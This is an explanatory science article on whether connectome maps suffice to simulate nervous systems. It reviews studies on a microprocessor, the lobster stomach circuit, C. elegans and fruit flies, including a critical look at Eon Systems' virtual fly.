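The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. This wiring map is in effect the chip's connectome. A simulation built from it can run old games and gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

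In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a simulated chip and compared the results with what engineers already know about it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds two numbers. That unit is built from smaller adders, each adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this hierarchy.

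Neuroscientists often study part of a brain by destroying it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did this to the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor to stay on. They then checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and counted a game as lost if its first frame never appeared. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

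The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need a particular transistor to start up when the other two games didn't. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that it contained transistors specifically for Donkey Kong. The causal finding is correct, but we learn very little from it about what the transistor does, and it probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

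The other analyses had similar problems.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some of which store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
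| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between pairs, but strong across the group | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that look much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall no effect of the accumulator (which holds results) on the other registers | The accumulator does affect them |
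| Reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

Several of these results are true, but none leads to the adder. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so neither damaging one part nor recording every part isolates a single function. Jonas and Kording also didn't look for parts within parts. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running when they damaged it, or had known in advance that there were adders to find. They used ordinary games because nobody can load custom code into an animal. Their study therefore shows that standard methods are not enough even with unlimited data, but it leaves open whether better methods would be.

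Jonas and Kording raise the obvious objection that chips are unlike brains. Neurons are analogue, work in parallel on a huge scale, and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one kind of component, does nothing at random, and cannot reorganise itself to make up for damage.

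One difference between processors and animals weakens the lesion result. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are stored in the game cartridges, so no transistor could be specialised for one game. An animal's wiring is specialised for what that animal does. Destroying a single neuron in a worm can noticeably change its behaviour, and the change may be a better clue to the neuron's role than a failed game is to a transistor's. The other methods are no more reliable in animals, because a brain's rhythms could also be by-products, and a neuron can respond to brightness without helping the animal to see.

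For someone who wants to copy a nervous system, the chip simulation is a success because it runs the games. Building it required only the wiring, the contents of the cartridge and the rule that a transistor follows, so nobody had to find the adders first. Jonas and Kording point out that this worked because a transistor's output depends on its inputs in a known and fixed way. Each neuron has its own version of that rule, and a map of the connections doesn't include it.

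### Many circuits, one rhythm

One way to find the missing rules is to adjust a model until it behaves like the animal. The circuit that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters is a good place to try this, because neuroscientists know its neurons and connections and its output is simple. Three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed, repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. The first group sets the pace and inhibits the other two, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition.

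Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, they describe choosing five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, each with different electrical properties. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero up to a strength that almost completely controls the receiving neuron. The other three synapses could have any of six. Prinz and her colleagues simulated every combination:

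5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 measurements fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to the maximum. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal.

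The result shows that a rhythm reveals little about the circuit that produces it. Picking one circuit out of 20,250,000 takes log₂(20,250,000), or about 24.3 bits of information. Knowing that the circuit produces a normal lobster rhythm supplies only about 5.5 of those bits. Prinz and colleagues also tried a much stricter match. They chose one circuit with a fast rhythm and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 measurements. That group contained 534 circuits, so about 9 bits were still missing, and across the group most of the synapses still took every strength tested.

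Conversely, circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed. So even a perfect map of the synapses, including their strengths, would not be enough to predict what this circuit does.

Which of the 452,516 circuits a modeller picks can matter even for a control program, which only has to get the behaviour right, because circuits that behave alike in one condition may behave differently in another. The real circuit produces many other patterns when certain chemicals reach it, and Prinz and colleagues expected that requiring the models to do the same would rule out some of the models. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, disturbing such circuits can also reveal differences between them. For example, injecting current into one neuron shifts the timing of the others by an amount that depends on the strengths of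 the connections. Interfering with an animal's circuits therefore reveals much more about them than only watching the animal does.

These results come from models and don't prove that real lobsters vary as much. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question that conclusion and discuss whether a database of models is a suitable way to reach it. But even if all lobsters had the same settings, a modeller who had only the rhythm could not tell which settings those were. Later models have the same problem. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of model circuits had rhythms with closely matched timing, yet 7 of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed ranges.

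A modeller can also keep all the settings that fit the data instead of choosing one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this for the crab's version of the circuit, using a neural network to estimate which combinations of 31 parameters are consistent with the data. Keeping them all shows what is still unknown and helps identify which experiment would narrow it down, but it does not supply the missing information.

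### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. With these it crawls, feeds, follows chemical traces to food, learns to avoid smells that accompany harm, and has something like sleep. Its wiring diagram appeared in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly from one cell to another. Researchers have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms, more than for any other animal.

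Nobody has yet turned these maps into a model that behaves like the whole worm. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) sets a reasonable standard for one. When connected to a simulated body, the model should reproduce the worm's behaviour, and how much that behaviour varies, under a range of conditions, stimuli and experimental disturbances. An ordinary modern computer could run a model of this size, so computing power isn't the obstacle. This counts against the view that complexity is the only obstacle, at least if complexity means size.

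The wiring diagram leaves out how strong most connections are, how quickly they act and often whether they excite or inhibit. Haspel and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that without such information nobody could predict the activity of even two connected neurons. Researchers can measure these properties with fine electrodes, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and only after cutting through the worm's tough outer layer. Many of the worm's neurons also produce graded signals instead of spikes, so the leaky integrate-and-fire formula suits them badly.

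Individual worms differ too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Both still behave like worms, as the lobster models would lead one to expect. But this variation makes it risky to combine data from several animals. If a strong synapse in one worm makes up for a weak one elsewhere in the same animal, a model that averages many worms may lose the balance each one had.

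Recordings of neural activity could supply some of what the map lacks. Researchers usually engineer the worm's neurons to produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium in the cell rises, as it does when the neuron is active. Of the studies of freely moving worms that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the largest recorded about 150 neurons at once in some 60 animals, for 16 minutes each. Scientific American reports that this is about half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of those in its head. The microscope took only 1.7 readings per second, so it missed faster changes in activity. As of September 2025, nobody had published a large set of recordings that covered 90% of a worm's neurons at once.

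### Signals that bypass the wires

Recordings show which neurons are active together, but not which ones drive the others. To test this directly, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons responded to a beam of light. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and watched the rest. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough when they activated the first to pass a strict statistical test.

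They then built a model from the wiring diagram to predict the same responses. It included indirect routes through the network, took the strengths of connections from the maps, and used gene activity to estimate which ones were inhibitory. They scored it with a standard measure:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *y*ᵢ is the measured response in pair *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted response and *ȳ* is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every pair scores 0. The wiring model scored below 0, although pairs for which it predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. Some pairs responded strongly when it predicted almost nothing. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the data improved the score, but the agreement was still poor.

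Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides. These drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should have stayed quiet according to the wiring model. The shortest wired routes to them depended on synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, the responses were weaker or absent.

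Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them as slow background changes. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped the possible neuropeptide links and found that the average neuron has more of these than synaptic links.

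The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers immobilised the worms, so they could hardly move. Even before that, the added genes had slowed their crawling to about 0.02 mm per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The wiring model also relied on guesses about timing, and bad guesses may partly explain its failure.

Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the wiring matters more than the 2023 result implied. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model that learned from part of the signal data and predicted the rest. When the researchers limited it to the connections in the real wiring diagram, it predicted responses well, even between neurons with no synapse between them, by using complicated indirect routes. It did badly with a scrambled diagram or no diagram. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concludes that most signalling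 travels along the wires. Neuropeptides may still be decisive for particular pairs of neurons.

The wiring diagram therefore seems to contain much of the information a modeller needs, but the model could use it only after training on data from experiments on living worms. This makes copying a nervous system look more promising than the 2023 result alone did, as long as somebody can do such experiments. They are feasible in a transparent worm with a few hundred neurons, but nobody could activate a cat's neurons one by one and watch all the others.

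### What the worm models can do

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate the whole animal. It combines the wiring diagram with a detailed physical model of the muscles and body. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control current through a neuron's membrane, so they estimated others from related channels in other species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation produces basic crawling. Signals passed from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the model was not yet fully embodied.

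BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop with 136 detailed model neurons, a body with 96 muscles and simulated surroundings. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrode measurements and extended those results to similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. That last step is risky because, as the lobster models show, many different sets of synapses might have passed the same test. So far the model reproduces only one of the worm's kinds of movement.

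More recent models have narrower aims. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines the wiring diagram with models of neural activity and the body to identify the pathways that lead from sensing to movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The modellers activated these neurons one at a time in the simulation, as Randi and colleagues had done in real worms, and compared the responses, which is a more demanding test than watching the model crawl.

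Another approach is to train a program on recordings without trying to reproduce the biology. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the resulting programs could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the amount of data doubled, which implies that predicting roughly nine times as far ahead would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. These programs predict brain activity without any sensory input or movement, so even one that predicted that far ahead would not be a control program.

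Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included neuropeptides. In October 2026, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, which describes running worm circuits on a brain-inspired chip, still listed incomplete biological data among the main barriers to neural simulation.

Researchers have never had complete data on the worm, so the failure to produce its program doesn't really show that complete data is insufficient. Boyden and Körding (2025) say in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that the existing datasets are too small to build a whole-worm model. The data on wiring, molecules and activity also come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. Boyden and Körding want researchers to record and disturb the neurons of a living worm, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal, and repeat this for many worms.

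Haspel and colleagues propose to work out how every neuron's output depends on its inputs by activating neurons singly and in combination. The worm's neurons form 45,451 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. At one test every 30 seconds, testing each once without a break would take 379 hours for the pairs and more than four years for the groups of three. Most neurons receive input from only a small part of the network, so the experimenters could skip most combinations. They would have to repeat the rest many times, because the same neuron often responds differently from one trial to the next.

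### A compiler from images to neurons

Even if that works for the worm, nobody could do the same in a large brain. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, March 2026) proposes getting around this with a program that translates images of brain tissue into the numbers a simulation needs, much as a compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Twenty-five researchers wrote the paper, including several of the people behind the worm proposal.

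Besides the wiring diagram, the compiler's input would include the shapes of the cells, which molecules are present and how they are arranged at each synapse, and where the tissue came from. Expansion microscopy could provide images of this detail. It swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and dyes mark particular proteins. For each synapse and each part of a neuron, the compiler would estimate properties such as how strongly and how fast it responds, how the response changes with use, and how much it varies at random. Each estimate would be a range, because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

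This approach avoids the problem in the lobster circuit by estimating each part separately instead of inferring them all from their combined behaviour. Neighbouring synapse strengths in Prinz's models mostly differed by a factor of about three. If one of those circuits were real tissue, a compiler accurate to within a factor of about 1.7 could usually identify the right strength for each synapse. That would leave only the electrical properties of the three neurons, which the compiler is also meant to estimate.

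Nobody can build the compiler yet, because a learning procedure would need many examples of tissue in which both the activity and the molecules of the same cells had been measured. Researchers would have to stimulate living cells, record the responses, repeat this with drugs or genetic changes that alter particular parts, and then image the molecules in those cells. Kording and colleagues think a useful compiler would probably need such paired measurements for hundreds of classes of synapse and many types of cell, each in several conditions. No standard dataset of this kind exists. They compare the situation to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded largely because biologists had already collected a large, consistent set of known shapes.

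If someone did train a compiler, it would not need recordings from every brain it was used on. Once researchers had measured a type of synapse in one piece of tissue, the compiler could recognise that type in images of another. This matters for a cat because imaging dead tissue gets faster and cheaper every few years, while current methods are far from able to record from most of the neurons in a living cat's brain.

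Some evidence suggests the idea could work. In some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in the response, and electron microscope images can reveal which chemical a fly's synapse releases. But an image of dead tissue can't directly show the chemical state the brain was in, and the number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as its strength. Small errors in millions of estimates might also add up. Artificial neural networks usually still work when engineers store their numbers less precisely, but nobody knows whether a simulated brain would tolerate similar imprecision. Kording and colleagues accept that the method might succeed in regular circuits and fail in the mammalian cortex, where cells vary much more.

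Kording and colleagues propose the retina as a first test because its input is light, its output is spikes, and biologists know its cell types well. The compiler would have to predict how the tissue responds to disturbances that were not in its training data, under scoring rules agreed beforehand. They say the research programme has failed if the compiler can't do this even in the retina.

The worm would be a second test of whether adding molecular images gives better predictions than the wiring alone. The measurements by Randi and colleagues are an obvious set of responses to predict. If the images barely improved the predictions, the missing information might be in something that an image of a dead worm doesn't preserve, such as the recent history of its neurons. Copying a cat's brain from dead tissue would then be much harder than the plan assumes, however good the images were.

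## How far the fruit fly has been turned into running software

The fruit fly has more than 500 times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have got further with it. They have wiring maps of whole fly brains, and two of these maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can also switch single types of neuron on or off in living flies, which lets them check a model one cell type at a time. No program yet does everything a fly does, but several reproduce particular behaviours, and one guides a simulated fly to the source of an odour.

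### From a wiring map to a program

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a guide by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, explains how modellers turn the fly's connectome into software. The first step is to write the connectome as a matrix *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*. If neuron 1 makes 40 synapses onto neuron 3, then *A*₃₁ is 40. Modellers make the entry positive if neuron *j* excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. They get the sign from a program that uses electron microscope images of synapses to predict which chemical the neuron releases. Most pairs of neurons are not directly connected, so nearly all the entries are zero.

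Each neuron then needs a rule for responding to its input. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the leaky integrate-and-fire formula with the same settings for all 127,400 neurons in their model of a fly's brain. The constant τ, which sets how fast charge leaks away, is 20 milliseconds. The input from a neuron's synapses, *g*, fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When neuron *j* fires, the input to neuron *i* changes 1.8 milliseconds later:

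*g*ᵢ → *g*ᵢ + 0.275 mV × *A*ᵢⱼ

A neuron rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV and then cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

Shiu and colleagues took nearly all these numbers from earlier models and recordings. They adjusted only the 0.275 mV, which sets how strongly every synapse in the brain acts. According to Minnick and colleagues, they chose it so that a taste of sugar would activate a motor neuron for the mouthparts, and the results held up when they changed it by 30%.

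A spike arriving through a single synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV, because the input fades and charge leaks away while the voltage is still rising. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses to act at once before it fires. The average connection in the map that Minnick and colleagues used has about three synapses, so a neuron usually needs input from many others at nearly the same time.

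Apart from the map, the whole program would fit on a page.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in their model and monitored MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the measured wiring.

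Researchers also compared the model with living flies. They engineered flies so that light would activate one type of neuron at a time, and tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four did have one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no effect for every type would have been right for 87%. The 10 successes out of 11 are better evidence for the model, since only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

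Biologists had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to it. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed MN9, but could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons in real flies and found both effects.

Grooming provided an independent test of the simulation. A fly cleans its antennae when something touches them, and a neuron called aBN1 helps to trigger the cleaning. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and recordings from flies showed the same result, although the direct connections alone might suggest that both groups would activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the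 model let the second group activate aBN1 too, but the researchers had not yet tried this in a fly.

Overall, 91% of the 164 testable predictions were correct, or 84% without the 106 types in the feeding experiment. Some errors arose because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that nothing has excited has no effect. For example, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly because it silences another neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. The model was also wrong about a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, as some of the worm's neurons do.

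These are short reactions, from a taste or touch to the neurons that start a movement. The model doesn't include hunger, so a simulated fly that has just eaten would respond to sugar the same way as a starving one.

### Fitting the missing numbers to a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to find separate properties for each type of cell. It modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

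The model used the wiring from the map, with all cells of a given type working in the same way. This left 734 unknown numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. A learning procedure adjusted these numbers until the network, with the help of a small decoder, could estimate the motion in film clips. The procedure used no recordings from neurons.

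The researchers trained 50 versions and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. Taken together, the versions got all 32 right. They also correctly identified two well-known families of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors.

Individual versions differed in the details. In a real fly, the cells called T4c respond to upward motion. In some versions T4c did the same, in some it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average errors on the film task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so having the direction backwards raised the average error by less than half a percent. The lobster's stomach circuit had the same problem, but for the fly one measurement helped a lot. When the researchers kept only the versions in which T4c preferred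 upward motion, two other types of cell also matched the real fly.

The wiring and the training were both necessary. Networks with the measured wiring but random settings predicted responses to brightness well but responses to direction poorly. Trained networks also did poorly if they included only which types of cell connect, without the connections between individual cells.

Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method worked partly because each neuron connects to few others. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew each neuron's true activity. With 10% of the possible connections present, the median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. With 80% present, it was only 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 in all cases.

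Brains are sparsely connected, so this is encouraging for larger animals. But the method also requires someone to say what a circuit is for, which is much easier for a motion detector than for most of a cat's cortex.

### A simulated fly that follows an odour

Neither of these models had a body to control. In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues reported connecting a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord to a physics simulation of a fly. Their network has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections. They kept every setting from Shiu and colleagues' model and did not train the network.

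Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, had 20 seconds to explore each of nine arenas. The arenas contained 32 odour sources in total, most of them behind walls. The control was a rewired network in which each neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but had its partners shuffled.

| What controlled the fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
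| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Program that knows where the sources are but stops at walls | 29.00 (91%) |

The researchers also recorded the leg commands from the successful runs and replayed them to a fly that started facing 30 degrees to one side. The replay ignored the network's output, so the fly could not correct its course, and it reached 2% of an arena's sources on average. A fly with the same starting direction, working senses and the network in control reached 94%.

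### The two rules that join network and body

Minnick and colleagues wrote two rules by hand to link the network to the body, and what the 95% means depends on them.

The first rule turns the surroundings into neural activity every 50 milliseconds. If the odour is stronger on the left, the left antenna's smell neurons fire faster and the right antenna's fire more slowly. If the upper part of an eye's view gets darker, the neurons that detect approaching objects on that side fire faster.

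The second rule turns neural activity into movement. A walking controller that comes with the simulated body produces the stepping rhythm, and the motor neurons for each leg only set how large its steps are. To steer towards an odour, the rule compares the strength of the odour on the two sides and shortens the steps on the stronger side. It multiplies them by:

1 − 0.8 · |*e*| · *v*

The quantity *e* comes from the difference in odour between the two sides, and a difference of only 0.3% brings it close to its maximum of 1. The other quantity, *v*, is the only one in the formula that comes from the network. Minnick and colleagues call it the valence. They count the spikes of the mushroom body's output neurons that drive approach, subtract the spikes of those that drive avoidance, and divide by a constant. If *v* is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns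 away.

With the measured wiring, *v* averaged 1.41. When *e* is at its maximum, the formula then gives a negative number, so the steps shrink to the rule's minimum of 30% of their length and the fly turns sharply. In the rewired control, *v* was 0.11, so the steps shrank by only about 9%, too little to steer the fly.

The network therefore signalled only that the odour was worth approaching, not where it was, and the rule steered the fly. Minnick and colleagues showed this by replacing *v* with a fixed value of 1.44 in an arena with three sources. Flies without a mushroom body had reached none of the sources, but with the fixed value they reached all three every time. The fixed value also raised the average number of sources reached by the rewired control from 0.10 to 2.55.

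The comparison between 95% and 18% shows that the measured wiring carries a signal from the smell neurons through several layers of cells to the right output neurons, while the shuffled wiring mostly loses it. That is a success for an untrained copy, but a much smaller one than finding an odour. The first rule also kept the total activity of the smell neurons constant, so the network did not have to distinguish a strong odour from a weak one.

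### Learning to avoid an odour

A fly learns to avoid an odour that it smells during an unpleasant experience. As it learns, dopamine weakens the synapses from the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which respond to odours, onto output neurons that drive approach. Minnick and colleagues added a version of this process to their network. While a reinforcement signal was on, a synapse weakened if the cells on both sides of it were active. The signal reached 8,377 connections in the parts of the mushroom body that handle unpleasant experiences.

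Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour. After six training episodes, none did, and they turned away from it. The output neurons that drive approach now fired 37 spikes in each 50-millisecond step, down from 103, while those that drive avoidance fired 49, down from 50. The valence, which is the approach count minus the avoidance count, all divided by 37.35, therefore fell from about 1.4 to about −0.3.

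The simulated flies had not learned to connect the odour with the unpleasant signal. Others that received the signal without the odour avoided the odour's source just as strongly afterwards. The odour activated 68% of the network's Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and about as many kept firing after the smell neurons fell silent. The Kenyon cells' synapses weakened whether or not there was an odour.

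Minnick and colleagues traced this to a loop between two groups of neurons in the antennal lobe, the first part of the brain to receive odour signals. In a real fly, some of these neurons excite the others largely through electrical synapses, or gap junctions. The map does not include these, and the network treats all the chemical synapses of the same neurons as if they worked at full strength. When the researchers reduced the output of this class of neuron to 15%, an odour activated about 6% of the Kenyon cells.

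Training then worked as it should. None of the 20 flies trained with the odour reached the odour's source afterwards, but all 20 that had received only the reinforcement did. The learned reversal in this version is closer to the real animal's, though the network's wiring no longer exactly matches the map.

The result also depends on how the second rule uses the mushroom body's output. If it adds up the spikes of all the output neurons, *v* can never be negative. In one such test, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour. The modellers had to know which neurons drive approach and which drive avoidance, and that knowledge came from experiments on living flies.

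### Where the wiring was not enough

Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly biologists already knew. Under criteria set in advance, a pathway passed if it activated its target, stopped doing so in the rewired control, and matched a measure of what happens in the animal. Seven passed, including sugar's effect on MN9, its suppression by bitter tastes, and the pathway from neurons that detect approaching objects to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump. Four failed outright, and the other four worked only under altered conditions or could not be scored properly. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the target's input.

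The escape response failed at the last step, where the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron for the jump did not. In the map, only 13 chemical synapses connect the two, or 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In a fly, electrical synapses also connect them, so the researchers added a connection by hand on each side to stand in for these. When this connection was as strong as 104 ordinary synapses, the motor neuron responded, and at 208 it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

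Steering went wrong in a different way. If an experimenter activates the neuron DNa02 on a real fly's left side, the fly turns left because its left legs take shorter steps. In the silent network, the left legs' motor neurons had no activity for DNa02 to reduce. Instead, DNa02 increased their activity, the left legs took larger steps, and the simulated fly turned right. Once the smell neurons supplied a constant background of activity, a related neuron, DNa01, turned the fly in the correct direction when activated on either side, but DNa02 did so only when activated on the right.

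DNa02 still counts among the seven passes, as does PFL3, another type of steering neuron. The test outside the body required only that the leg motor neurons be more active on the side where the researchers had activated the neuron. In the body, that difference turns the simulated fly the opposite way from a real one. So the score of seven out of 15 somewhat overstates how well the simulation reproduces steering.

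The map can also be wrong about whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. A large neuron called APL inhibits the Kenyon cells in a real fly, but the image-reading program classed it as excitatory, and Minnick and colleagues left the error in to test the map as read. Correcting the error reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%, which is still far too many.

Most of these failures point to a specific missing feature, such as electrical synapses or background activity. Modellers can add one feature at a time and repeat the same tests. This is more useful than adjusting a model until it walks, because a failure in an adjusted model may have no identifiable cause.

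### Eon's virtual fly

Seven months earlier, the San Francisco company Eon Systems had attracted far more attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards some food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes a combination of existing parts: Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and the simulated body that Minnick and colleagues later used. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust activates the touch neurons of the antennae, and if certain neurons in the brain model then fire, the body starts grooming.

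A few neurons control everything the virtual fly does, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In the virtual fly, one pair sets the direction, another type sets the speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the leg movements. The visual model runs, but the account describes its activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

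Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, is quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* as saying that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way. Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by getting the fly's body to walk with a simulation of a worm's nervous system, using a further network trained to translate between the two. The same doubt applies to other fly bodies controlled by reinforcement learning, including the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, unless a version with rewired connections does worse.

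This criticism is strong for Eon's walking, which comes from the trained controllers. It is weaker for feeding, because sugar hardly ever activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. But they had already found this without simulating a body. Eon's video mainly added a way for the fly's movements to change what it sensed next, and Eon had not published a comparison showing how much the wiring contributed.

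According to a version of the announcement reposted by Human Progress, the earlier brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This matches the feeding experiment, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. If the figure comes from there, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether activating a type of neuron lifts the proboscis. Always predicting "no" would be right 87% of the time. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the virtual fly is not a full copy.

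### The fly that played Doom

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps the 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within three days, a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, had connected a simulation of that nervous system to the video game Doom.

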